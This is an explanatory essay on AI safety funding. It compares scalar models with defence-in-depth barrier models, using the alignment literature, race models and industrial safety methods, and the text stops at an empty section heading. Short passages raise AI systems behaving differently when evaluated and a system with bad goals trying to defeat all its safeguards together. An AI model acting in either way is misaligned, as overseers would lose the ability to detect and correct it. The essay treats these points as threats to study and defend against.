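# Is AI Safety One Accumulating Quantity or a Set of Failure Barriers?

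## The question and the terms it uses

AI alignment is the work of making artificial intelligence systems behave as people intend. It matters most for systems so capable that a failure could be catastrophic, such as a lasting loss of human control over them. Researchers have proposed many techniques, and developers use several of them routinely, but none works in all circumstances. Research money is limited, so someone has to decide which work to fund.

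A funder with one grant to give might have to choose between two proposals. One team would improve the technique that works best today. The other would develop a technique that is clearly weaker, and will probably stay weaker, but works on a different principle. The weaker technique could be the better use of the grant if it works in exactly the cases where the stronger one fails, even though the stronger one is better when each is judged on its own merits. If both fail in the same cases, the weaker one adds almost nothing. To choose well, the funder needs a view of how safety measures combine.

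Real funders face this choice. The UK government's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a research fund, in 2025. The fund's first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million, according to the institute's page *The Alignment Project*. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million. It explained in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that much of its own alignment effort goes into methods meant to keep pace with more capable systems. OpenAI wanted outsiders to do "uncorrelated" work, which would still matter if today's dominant methods turn out not to scale as expected.

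### Alignment and the techniques for it

Researchers use the word "alignment" for two slightly different things. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a property of a system, namely its tendency to use its abilities in keeping with what people intend and value. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the activity of creating or modifying AI so that its behaviour, goals and values are the intended ones. The Consensus adds that current work mostly concerns behaviour. That is a limitation, because good behaviour in a test doesn't establish good goals. Some recent systems can recognise when they are being evaluated and act differently as a result.

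An alignment technique is a method for making an AI system aligned, usually through its training. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) chose seven techniques as representative and asked which of them would fail under the same conditions.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the most established of the seven. People compare pairs of outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and training then pushes the system towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used it to train systems on Atari games and simulated robots, with human feedback on less than 1% of the systems' interactions with their environment. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback replaces some or all of the human judgements with those of a model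 that compares outputs against written principles. In *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), around ten principles replaced all human labels for harmfulness, but people still labelled outputs for helpfulness.

Human feedback works only as far as people can tell good output from bad, and they often can't when the system is more capable than they are. In weak-to-strong generalization, developers accept this limit and train a strong model on labels from a weaker supervisor, hoping it will outperform the supervisor. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at roughly the level of GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically closed about half the gap between the weak model's performance and its own performance when trained on correct labels. Results were much poorer for predicting which chatbot answers people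 prefer, which is the task that reward models perform.

In debate, two AI systems argue for their answers in front of a human judge, and training rewards the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, based the method on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and acknowledged that only experiments can settle whether this holds in a given setting. Buhl (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outlined how debate could make a system safe, with research problems still to solve before the argument would be compelling. In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer those, and the model learns to produce the person's combined answer directly. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, got this to work on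 five toy problems, using a hand-written algorithm in place of the person.

In representation engineering, researchers find the pattern of activity inside a model that accompanies a concept such as honesty, then monitor or alter it. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) used this approach to raise accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, by 18.1 percentage points.

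*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that would explain observations and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. It could also vet the actions of systems that do pursue goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. The bound depends on assumptions about the training process and about how rare dangerous predictors are to begin with. One stage of the design, which sorts raw text into observed facts and mere claims, is so far a list of requirements rather than an algorithm.

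So the funder's second proposal isn't contrived. Debate and Scientist AI are both much less developed than human feedback and rest on different principles.

### Failure, barriers and a small calculation

Dung and Mai define a failure mode as a condition under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. The condition can hold without the technique failing. For example, debate has a failure mode if people are as easy to persuade of falsehoods as of truths, but a particular debate might still reach the right answer. Human feedback has a failure mode when raters can't judge what they are rating. Burns and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code, which no human reviewer could reliably call safe or dangerous.

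The probability of failure is the chance that a measure does not stop a catastrophe that would happen without it. For some measures this is close to a frequency. For example, an engineer can run a filter on a thousand harmful requests and count the misses. There is nothing to count for a technique meant for systems that nobody has built yet, so the probability is somebody's degree of belief, and two well-informed people can disagree widely about it.

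A barrier is a measure that can by itself stop a catastrophe when the other measures have failed. A measure can be a barrier even if it works only half the time, but it doesn't count if all it does is help another measure work. For example, cleaner data for a reward model may be very valuable, but it won't stop a catastrophe if training on human feedback fails anyway. Barriers can include more than alignment techniques. Developers can also monitor a finished system and intervene when it misbehaves, which the *Singapore Consensus* classes as control.

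Defence in depth is the practice of relying on several barriers instead of one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a model with safety training, input filters, output filters, and content monitors. The report's glossary describes it as multiple layers of "independent" safeguards. It seems better to leave "independent" out of the definition, since a developer can install four layers without knowing whether they are independent.

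Independence means that the failure of one barrier leaves the probability that another fails unchanged. Stating this exactly takes the idea of conditional probability. Write P(B fails | A fails) for the probability that barrier B fails given that barrier A has failed; put in terms of counts, it is the share of A's failures on which B fails as well. The two are independent when

P(B fails | A fails) = P(B fails).

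Joint failure is the failure of all barriers on the same occasion. For two barriers its probability is always

P(A fails) × P(B fails | A fails),

and under independence this reduces to the two separate failure probabilities multiplied together.

Suppose the funder's two proposals cost the same, and there are 1,000 occasions on which an AI system would cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it. Technique A, the best available, fails on 100 of them. The first proposal would reduce that to 50. The second would leave A as it is and add technique B, which fails on 300 of the 1,000. If A and B are both barriers, then with both in place a catastrophe happens only when both fail on the same occasion.

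If A and B fail independently, B fails on 30% of A's failures, the same rate as on everything else. That leaves 30 catastrophes, so adding the weak technique is better than improving the strong one.

But suppose B fails on 80 of the 100 occasions when A fails, and on 220 of the other 900. B's overall record is still 300 failures in 1,000, so somebody who tested B alone would see no difference from the independent case. This time 80 catastrophes remain, and the money would have done more good spent on A. The two purchases are equally good if B fails on 50 of the 100 occasions when A fails, and B is better if it fails on fewer.

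The arithmetic also assumes that A and B can run together, which Dung and Mai caution isn't guaranteed. Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong generalization and representation engineering all fit how developers now train models, but debate and iterated amplification assume that a system acquires its abilities and its alignment in the same process.

### Three pictures of safety

That calculation assumes a picture of safety in which barriers stand between a system and a catastrophe. People also use two other pictures, and it is easy to switch between the three without noticing, because people can use any of them to justify funding a wide range of research.

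On one view, alignment is a problem with a solution, and AI becomes safe when somebody finds it. Dung and Mai call this the "unitary model" and regard it as the field's traditional view. A funder who holds it looks for the research most likely to produce a technique that practically never fails. This funder sees little value in A, with 50 failures, or B, with 300, except for where work on each might lead. The funder may well back a dozen different programmes, since nobody knows which will succeed. The plan is still to rely only on the technique that succeeds, so this isn't defence in depth, though it may look like it from the outside.

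A scalar model instead treats safety as one number, and any kind of safety effort adds to it at some exchange rate. Better reward models, a new filter and a year of research on the insides of networks all go into the same total. Partial progress counts for much more in this model than it does for someone waiting for a complete solution. A funder using the model estimates how much safety each proposal buys for the money and pays for the best rate. A weak technique can win funding if it adds enough safety for its price, but it gets no extra credit for being built on a different principle. The figures of 30 and 80 joint failures don't affect this funder's decision, because B's exchange rate doesn't depend on where A fails.

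On the barrier picture, a catastrophe happens only when every barrier fails on the same occasion. The funder therefore mainly needs to know how often the new measure would fail when the existing ones have already failed, and its overall failure rate is only a rough guide to that. The funder might pass over a good technique because it fails in the same conditions as the existing measures, and pay for a mediocre one that doesn't. Improving A can still be the right decision, as it was in the example when B failed in 80 of the 100 cases where A failed.

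The barrier picture has something in common with each of the others. Like an attempted complete solution, each barrier is meant to be enough on its own, but the people who install it expect it to fail sometimes. A funder with a scalar model and a funder who thinks in barriers will often agree that many imperfect measures are better than a few, but they disagree about whether the value of a new measure depends on which measures are already in place.

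OpenAI's grant shows that it can be hard to tell from a funding decision which model of safety motivated it. The company argued that today's dominant methods may not scale, which would fit a search for one complete solution to replace them. It also observed that big laboratories have no comparative advantage over independent researchers on many kinds of question. That is a point about getting more for the money, which fits a scalar model. "Uncorrelated" work could be a bet on research that succeeds where the mainstream fails, or it could add a barrier alongside the mainstream methods. Dung and Mai would count either as useful, because they favour stacking techniques but also see value in keeping some in reserve for when conditions change.

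## Safety as a single quantity

A funder who treats safety as one number has to decide how each kind of work adds to it. The simplest rule is a weighted sum. Let x₁, x₂ and so on be the money that goes to each kind of safety work, and let k₁, k₂ and so on be the exchange rates, meaning the amount of safety that one unit of money buys. Total safety is then

S = k₁x₁ + k₂x₂ + … + kₙxₙ.

Risk falls as S rises, and a common choice is

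risk = e^(−S),

where e is about 2.718. With no safety work S is 0 and a catastrophe is certain. Each further unit of S multiplies the risk by about 0.37, and adding 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) halves it. If the risk without safety work is only 20%, the formula becomes 0.2 × e^(−S) and everything else stays the same.

Treating safety as a sum assumes that different kinds of effort can replace each other. If each unit of spending adds 0.5 units of safety in one kind of work and 0.3 in another, a funder can cut 3 units of spending from the first, add 5 to the second, and leave the world exactly as safe as before. It also assumes that these rates stay constant however much the funder has already spent, on the same work or on anything else.

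Finally, no rate is negative, which implies that more safety work never makes things worse. This may not hold, because some safety work also makes AI more capable. Dung and Mai point out, for example, that human feedback makes a model that has finished only its first stage of training much more usable, as well as safer.

### Dividing a budget

Suppose the funder has 6 units of money and the two options above. Spending everything on the better one gives S = 6 × 0.5 = 3 and a risk of 5.0%. An even split gives S = 3 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.3 = 2.4 and a risk of 9.1%. Moving a unit to the weaker option lowers S by 0.2. With constant rates, the best plan for any budget and any number of options is to put all the money into one kind of work, unless two are tied for first place.

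This makes it difficult to defend a broad portfolio with the formula. But hardly anyone expects the rates to stay constant, because the first few researchers on a problem usually find the easy improvements and later ones find less. Replacing each kx with k × ln(1 + x), where ln is the natural logarithm, is a simple way to account for this. The first bit of money still buys safety at the old rate k, but after x units the rate has fallen to k/(1 + x).

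The funder now starts with the better option and spends two-thirds of a unit on it, which lowers its rate from 0.5 to 0.3. After that, the funder should split the remaining money between both options. With 6 units, the best division is 4 for the better option and 2 for the other, because the rates are then 0.5/5 and 0.3/3, which both equal 0.1. By the rule of equal marginal returns, the last bit of money should buy the same amount of safety everywhere the funder spends. If it bought more in one place, moving money there would lower the risk.

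| Money on the better and the weaker option | Risk with constant rates | Risk with diminishing returns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 and 0 | 5.0% | 37.8% |
| 4 and 2 | 7.4% | 32.2% |
| 3 and 3 | 9.1% | 33.0% |

The risks in the last column are higher because the same money buys less, so the figures are best compared within each column. With diminishing returns, a funder who isn't sure of the rates can split the money evenly and do almost as well as with the best division.

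The weaker option gets its 2 units only because the better one is becoming crowded. It would get the same 2 units if both options failed in exactly the same cases.

### Safety as a tax in a race

Safety can slow developers down, which isn't a problem for the funder. What developers give up to make a system safe is called the safety tax. It can be money, but Dung and Mai say it is often mainly lost performance. Their extreme example is a proposal to build nothing more capable than the AI of 2010. Such systems couldn't cause a catastrophe, but developers would lose so much performance that many would refuse.

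*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) includes this tax in a mathematical model in which n teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − E, where E measures enmity between teams. If E = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

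Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth sE more to it than losing to a rival, so it gains sEε/µ. But it wins with probability 1/n anyway, and in that case the lower safety costs it ε, so the expected cost is ε/n. The team has no reason to change its safety level when gain and cost are equal, which happens at

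s = µ / (nE).

If that exceeds 1, every team chooses complete safety. With µ = 1 and E = 1, two teams each choose s = 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the risk is 80%.

Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities can increase risk. Take two teams with µ = 2 and E = 1. If they know nothing about capabilities, both choose complete safety and there is no risk. If each knows only its own capability, teams with low capability skimp on safety, and the formulas give a risk of 33%. If both teams' capabilities are public, the leader skimps on safety whenever the other team is close behind, and the risk is 42%. Knowing nothing about capabilities was always safest in the model, although Armstrong and colleagues found that public information can be safer than private information when µ and E are both low.

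The model assumes a fixed tax, in which a team gives up one unit of score for each unit of safety. With a tax of t units of score, the same argument gives s = µ/(tnE), so doubling the tax halves the safety that each team chooses. The score that a team gives up for safety, t × s, stays at µ/(nE) whatever the tax is. Competition therefore determines how much score the teams are willing to give up, and the tax determines how much safety they get for it. This is a good argument for research that lowers the tax of existing techniques, even if it makes them no more reliable.

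The model leaves out what s is made of. A team that halves its testing and a team that drops one of its two monitoring systems can end up at the same s, and in the model they are then equally dangerous.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If total resources are fixed, splitting the industry into more firms shifts resources towards speed and raises the risk. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching the goal has negative expected value for them. Dziuda told the University of Chicago's policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that this happens because a catastrophe caused by a rival would harm a firm even if it had dropped out, so it may as well try to win. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up the race, but if there are few firms it can also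 make the race safer, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety.

### How much to spend

Economists have used similar models to ask how much a whole society should give up for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, studied the hazard rate δ, which is the chance per year of human extinction or an equally permanent loss. They set

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β,

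where δ̄ is a constant and A is the level of technology, which also sets the most that people could consume. The variable x is the fraction of this that they do consume, so 1 − x is what they give up for safety. Since α is positive, better technology raises the hazard if x stays the same.

They require β to be greater than 1, so giving up consumption for safety has diminishing returns. With β = 2, giving up the first tenth of consumption removes 19% of the original hazard, and giving up the last tenth removes only 1%. They also require β to be greater than α, so a society whose technology improves could keep its consumption constant, put all the growth into safety, and see the hazard fall.

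A planner who balances consumption against survival gives up no consumption for safety at first, because people are poor and extra consumption is worth a lot to them. The hazard therefore rises with technology. Later the planner gives up more and more consumption, keeping the marginal value of safety equal to the marginal value of consumption. If extra consumption loses its value quickly enough as people get richer, the hazard eventually falls so fast that humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely. In the simulation, the chance of surviving indefinitely, starting from 2024, is about 65%. The hazard peaks around 2049, but the parameters were chosen to put the peak about there, so the date isn't a forecast.

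From this they argue that faster technological progress usually lowers total risk, because society spends less time at each dangerous level and gets rich enough to buy safety sooner. In the simulation, a sudden ten-year jump forward raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. The argument applies to risks that come from having a technology, but the effect of speed is ambiguous if the danger comes from developing it. In a later version with the same title, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

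The variable x covers both bans on risky production and spending on things like pandemic detection, so in the model a society that gives up 5% of its consumption gets the same hazard whichever it chooses. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge a related limit, that their basic result applies to speeding up every technology evenly. They add that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well do more against pandemics than changing the overall speed of research.

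Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, used a formula closer to the one at the start of this section:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ × e^(−αNx).

Here δ(x) is a one-time risk of extinction from AI, δ₀ is that risk if nobody spends anything, and N people each spend x. Spending can remove at most a fraction φ of the risk, and α measures how effective the spending is. The exponent αNx is a scalar S that includes only one kind of effort.

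In the baseline case δ₀ is 1%, half of it is removable, and spending a full year's GDP would halve the removable part. The risk arrives after ten years. Jones values an American life at $10 million, a standard figure in US policy, and gives no weight to future generations. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year. Over ten years this comes to 1.58 years' GDP, which cuts the removable risk from 0.5% to about 0.17% and leaves a total risk of 0.67%.

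That amount is large for a third of a 1% risk because each life is valued at $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than US GDP per person, which is about $85,000.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with other values for the uncertain numbers. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it. Optimal spending rises with effectiveness only up to a point. It would be 7.2% of GDP if spending a year's GDP removed 20% of the removable risk, and 12.5% if it removed 80%. Both are below the baseline, because ineffective methods aren't worth much money and very effective ones don't need as much.

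Jones's formula doesn't include what the money buys. Two research programmes with the same budget have the same x, even if one funds ten copies of a single idea and the other funds ten different ideas. The difference could only enter through φ and α, which are inputs to the model. I expect φ in particular to depend on how varied the funded ideas are, since more spending on the same techniques can't remove a risk that defeats all of them.

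### Safety knowledge that builds up over time

In the newest models S is a stock of knowledge. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The monthly hazard is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × Ḟ] × e^(−S),

where F is the capability of the best system and Ḟ is how fast it is rising. The first term is the danger of having such a system at all, and the second is the danger of training a stronger one. Safety research adds to S, and S reduces both dangers by the same factor. What researchers learn early protects everything that comes later.

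Gan takes most of the scenario's key numbers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. These are the group's judgements, and other forecasters give much lower risks. An AI company uses 5% of its computing power for safety research, and a month of this removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Returns diminish steeply, so the company would learn only 2.7 times as fast if it moved all its computing power to safety.

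A regulator in this model promises a ceiling on monthly risk and a limit on delay. Without any safety knowledge, the risk from just having the final system would be about 57 times the ceiling, so safety knowledge, S, has to reach ln 57, or about 4.05. Even with all computing power devoted to safety, this takes 17.2 of the 30 months the regulator allows. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can keep both promises. Gan points out that nobody has measured this productivity in units of hazard, although everything in the model depends on it.

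*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses the same hazard formula to compare two sources of extra computing power for safety: customers and research on more capable systems. The comparison is again at the margin, based on how much hazard each source removes per unit of service that customers lose. If customers gave up 11.5% of the services they would have received during the period, with the safety work concentrated early, the risk would fall from 75% to 51%.

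*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) also uses this hazard formula, in a model of a race among three companies. The racing companies finish in 18 months, with a risk of 75%. A common rule that served their joint interests would extend this to 69 months and reduce the risk to 4.1%. Requiring every company to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, without slowing the race, would only reduce the risk to 53.6%. With these numbers, five times as much computing power for safety makes learning about 1.6 times as fast, whereas the common rule gives researchers almost four times as long to learn.

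All three papers put alignment, interpretability and testing into a single stock. They also assume in their main scenario that knowledge keeps its value as systems become more capable. That is a strong assumption for human feedback, which depends on human judgement.

### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

Whether a sum is a good summary depends on how the efforts combine. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* distinguishes three basic cases for a system whose reliability depends on many people. In the total effort case, reliability depends on the sum of everyone's efforts; in the weakest link case, on the smallest effort; and in the best shot case, on the largest.

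Two people can divide 6 units of effort as 5 and 1 or as 3 and 3. If safety depends on total effort, the two splits are equally good. If it depends on the weakest link, the even split is better, because the smallest effort is 3 instead of 1. If it depends on the best shot, the uneven split is better, because the largest effort is 5 instead of 3. So a funder can test a scalar model by asking whether it matters where the next unit of effort goes when everyone is equally skilled. If it does, the sum has left something out.

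AI safety has additive, weakest-link and best-shot problems. When people look for ways around a filter, their hours of work roughly add up, though they find less in later hours. Protecting a model from theft is closer to a weakest-link problem if copies are kept in several data centres, since a thief needs only one copy. Finding a technique that everyone can then use is a best-shot problem. Stopping a particular catastrophe with several barriers is also a best-shot problem, because only one barrier has to hold.

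The difference also affects who is willing to contribute. In theory, people should leave the work to others least often under the weakest link and most often under the best shot. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) confirmed this experimentally in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*. If the important alignment techniques are ones that any developer could copy, each developer has a reason to wait for somebody else to invent them, which is an argument for public research funds.

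The models above differ from the barrier picture in using a single number for safety within each company, but they don't add up safety across companies. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the safety of the company that wins the race matters. In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any company ruins all of them, so one careless company can undo much of what the others achieve.

### Are the efforts interchangeable?

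The scalar model's main advantage is that it needs few numbers. Jones could estimate how much a society should spend on safety without listing every alignment technique and how each might fail. For the same reason, researchers can use the race models to compare a race between two companies with a race among five. A model with dozens of interacting techniques would probably be too complicated for either purpose.

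The simplification is also harmless in the common case where total spending changes but each programme's share stays the same, as when a government doubles every programme's safety budget. Risk then depends only on the total, even if the programmes interact in complicated ways. A curve of risk against spending can describe this correctly, although somebody still has to estimate it.

The scalar model becomes unreliable when the funder changes the proportions of each kind of work, as happens in a choice between two proposals. Setting S = −ln(risk) doesn't solve this, because it turns any level of risk into a single number under every model of safety, including one with barriers. The scalar model also requires each kind of work to add a fixed amount to S, whatever else the funder has bought.

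The earlier choice between improving technique A and adding technique B shows how this claim can fail. Halving A's failures raises S by 0.69. Adding B raises it by 1.20 if the two fail independently, but by only 0.22 if B fails on 80% of A's failures. B's exchange rate is more than five times as high in the first case, so the funder can't set it without knowing how often B fails when A does.

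## Safety as a set of independent barriers

The value of technique B depends on how often it fails when A has already failed. Engineers face the same problem whenever they put one safeguard behind another. In nuclear power and the chemical industry, they have mostly dealt with it by requiring safeguards to be independent, because they can then judge B by its own failure rate alone.

### The Swiss cheese model

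The best-known picture of layered safety comes from the psychologist James Reason, who in *Human error* (Reason, 2000) compared the defences of high-technology systems to slices of Swiss cheese. The slices include equipment such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, people such as pilots and surgeons, and the procedures they follow. Every slice has holes that keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, which comes instead when the holes in many slices line up for a moment. According to *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020), Reason took about ten years to develop the model, with direct influence from John Wreathall.

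The picture doesn't explain why the holes line up. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (2005) describes holes that open and close at random and align by chance. If so, the barriers fail independently, and a few decent ones should make accidents extremely rare.

Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, defended Reason's model against critics who took it for a row of dominoes, where each failure causes the next. In the model, the second barrier normally holds when the first one fails. Hopkins accepts that independent barriers would almost never all fail at once, but thinks major accidents happen because barriers that were supposed to be in place weren't, often for organisational reasons. Hopkins adds in a footnote that real barriers often aren't fully independent, and that this is no fault of the model. That seems fair, since nothing in the model's diagram requires independence.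 But it also means that nobody can work out from the diagram how much safety another barrier would add.

### Five levels in a nuclear plant

The nuclear industry has a more definite scheme. INSAG, a group of experts that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, sets out five levels of defence in *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996). Each level takes over if the one before it fails.

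| Level | Objective | Main means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Cautious design, high quality in construction and operation |
| 2 | Control abnormal operation and detect failures | Control and protection systems, surveillance |
| 3 | Control the accidents that the design allows for | Engineered safety features, accident procedures |
| 4 | Control severe conditions and limit their consequences | Additional measures, accident management |
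| 5 | Limit the harm from large radioactive releases | Emergency response outside the plant |

Whether a level is a barrier depends on what counts as the catastrophe. Level 5 isn't a barrier against a release of radioactive material, because evacuating a town can't stop one, but it may still be a barrier against mass deaths.

Prevention has priority in this scheme, because a plant that has left its normal state generally performs worse and is harder to predict. The later levels don't justify gaps in the earlier ones, and operators may not run a plant with one level missing just because the other four are in place.

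INSAG calls the independence of the levels "a key element", but recognises that it isn't possible for some events. No independent set of levels could deal with a sudden break in a reactor's pressure vessel, so designers have to make such a break very unlikely through their choice of materials, regular inspection and extra safety margins. A fire, flood or earthquake can also damage several levels at once. Almost thirty years later, INSAG's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024) found the concept still valid, but said that plants needed to apply it better, including by ensuring adequate independence between levels.

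### Credits in powers of ten

Chemical engineers use a method called layer of protection analysis to quantify the risk of one accident scenario at a time. The analyst estimates how often the initiating event occurs, multiplies that frequency by each layer's probability of failing when needed, and compares the result with a target.

The analyst works in powers of ten for simplicity. A layer that fails at most one time in ten gets one credit, and each further credit means one-tenth as many failures. The training course *Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA)* gives one credit to an operator who responds to an alarm and two to a spring-loaded relief valve in clean service. It gives three to the best automatic shutdown system in its table, which fails once in 1,000 demands.

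The course works through the example of a distillation column that can burst if a control loop wrongly closes a valve. The loop fails about once in ten years. When it does, a relief valve fails to release the pressure one time in 100, so the column would burst about once in 1,000 years. The target is once in 100,000 years. The column is therefore two credits short, a factor of 100, and the designers could make up the difference with an automatic shutdown system that fails at most once in every 100 times it is needed.

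A layer has to meet four conditions to earn any credit:

- It must be designed to prevent the particular hazard in question.
- It must be independent of the event that starts the accident and of every other credited layer.
- It must reduce the risk at least tenfold.
- People must be able to check that it still works.

Staff training and preventive maintenance do not count as barriers, because they work by making other layers more reliable. For the same reason, cleaner data for a reward model is not a barrier either.

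Whether a safeguard earns credit depends on the scenario. Primatech's *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA* gives the example of an accident that starts with an operator's mistake. A safeguard that needs the same operator to act can't earn credit there, although it might if a machine had failed instead. When two layers share a cause of failure, only one counts, and a cautious analyst credits the less reliable one.

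In practice, people often award credits too freely. *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026), a conference paper by two of the main writers of the method's first textbook and a colleague, gives relief valves as one example. Several companies found that the valves themselves failed between 0.1% and 2% of the time. But workers had left a neighbouring valve closed by mistake 1% to 4% of the time, even where a tag marked it as sealed open, and a relief valve behind a closed valve does nothing. The committee for a later guidebook therefore allowed such a relief valve only one credit, which corresponds to a 10% failure rate, until the site had shown that it could do better.

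Some organisations also get credits by dividing one system into two on paper. A shutdown system might have two sensors and two valves but a single controller. If the analyst counts it as two systems with one sensor and one valve each, the calculated risk falls, even though a controller failure can disable both. Bridges and colleagues say that the method can't be used if layers aren't independent. The analyst then needs a fault tree or an event tree, which follows combinations of failures through the system.

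After an explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, the UK's Health and Safety Laboratory looked at how companies with similar sites used the method. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined seven companies' studies in detail, all from sites that could cause a major explosion. Some studies handled the links between starting events and protection layers inconsistently. Others split a starting event into several steps and multiplied their probabilities as if the steps were independent, which could make the event look unrealistically rare. Only one study tested how far its answer depended on an uncertain input. Seven studies are too few to show how common these mistakes were across the industry.

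### Stacking imperfect techniques

Behind the credits is the multiplication rule. If n barriers fail independently with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the probability of joint failure is

p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

If N independent barriers each fail with probability p, the probability that they all fail together is p^N. For example, four alignment techniques that each fail 30% of the time would all fail together only 0.8% of the time. It is easy to confuse p^N with (1 − p)^N, the probability that every technique works, which is 24% in this example.

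This is the mathematical case for combining imperfect alignment techniques instead of waiting for a perfect one. If the argument holds, knowing how a technique can fail isn't enough reason to reject it, as long as another technique is likely to work in those cases. A developer could train a system to have good goals, limit its capabilities, and restrict what it can access, without relying fully on any of these.

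A capable system with bad goals might look for ways around all the safeguards and defeat them together. One answer to this objection is that the system wouldn't know exactly which safeguards it faced, and might set off an alarm by trying to find out. Limits on its capabilities would also leave it less able to defeat the rest. These are reasons to expect some barriers to hold after others have failed, but they don't come close to showing that the barriers fail independently. Suppose that each of the four techniques fails 30% of the time on its own, but that each one after the first fails 70% of the time once those before it have failed. All four then fail together about 10% of the time, roughly 13 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

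In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak argued that making AI safe will take defence in depth, with safety work at every stage from training to monitoring, rather than a single brilliant idea. He was giving a personal opinion, not making a commitment on behalf of an employer.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes independence in its definition of the approach, but a particular model's safeguards may not be independent. A developer could test this by running the second safeguard on the harmful requests that got past the first and comparing its failure rate on them with its failure rate on harmful requests in general. In a chemical plant, the second layer would get no credit for reducing risk until someone had shown that it was independent.

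### Three layers against extinction

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, applied a product model to whole classes of risk. People can prevent a catastrophe, respond to it before it becomes global, or be resilient enough for some to survive and recover. The probability that a given risk causes extinction is

p = c × g × e,

where c is the probability that the risk causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that this catastrophe becomes global, and e is the probability that a global catastrophe leads to extinction. Since g and e are conditional on the earlier layers having failed, the formula is correct even if the layers aren't independent.

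A funder should therefore compare relative improvements. Suppose c is 50%, g is 20% and e is 10%, so that p is 1%. Halving any of the three halves p. But taking five percentage points off c only reduces p to 0.9%, while taking five points off e reduces it to 0.5%. So the funder should ask which probability is cheapest to halve. A probability close to 100% may be very hard to halve, and then the money is better spent elsewhere. For instance, once a large asteroid has hit the Earth, there may be little anyone can do to keep the damage from becoming global, so it makes more sense to work on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies.

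Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that a large enough budget should go to all three layers because spending has diminishing returns, as in the scalar model. A small budget may therefore still be best spent on a single layer.

They acknowledge that they left out interactions between layers, which can matter a lot because work on one layer can change which threats reach the next. Suppose 100 threats get past prevention. Response always fails against 20 of them and fails against one in ten of the other 80, so 28 become global catastrophes. Better prevention then stops 50 of those 80. This halves c but raises g from 28% to 46%, so 23 global catastrophes remain, rather than the 14 there would be if g had stayed the same.

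Their scheme also covers an AI system that learns unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them from interfering with its goals. Resilience may be weaker against such a deliberate attacker than against an asteroid, since it can anticipate people's plans for survival.

### When the two pictures agree

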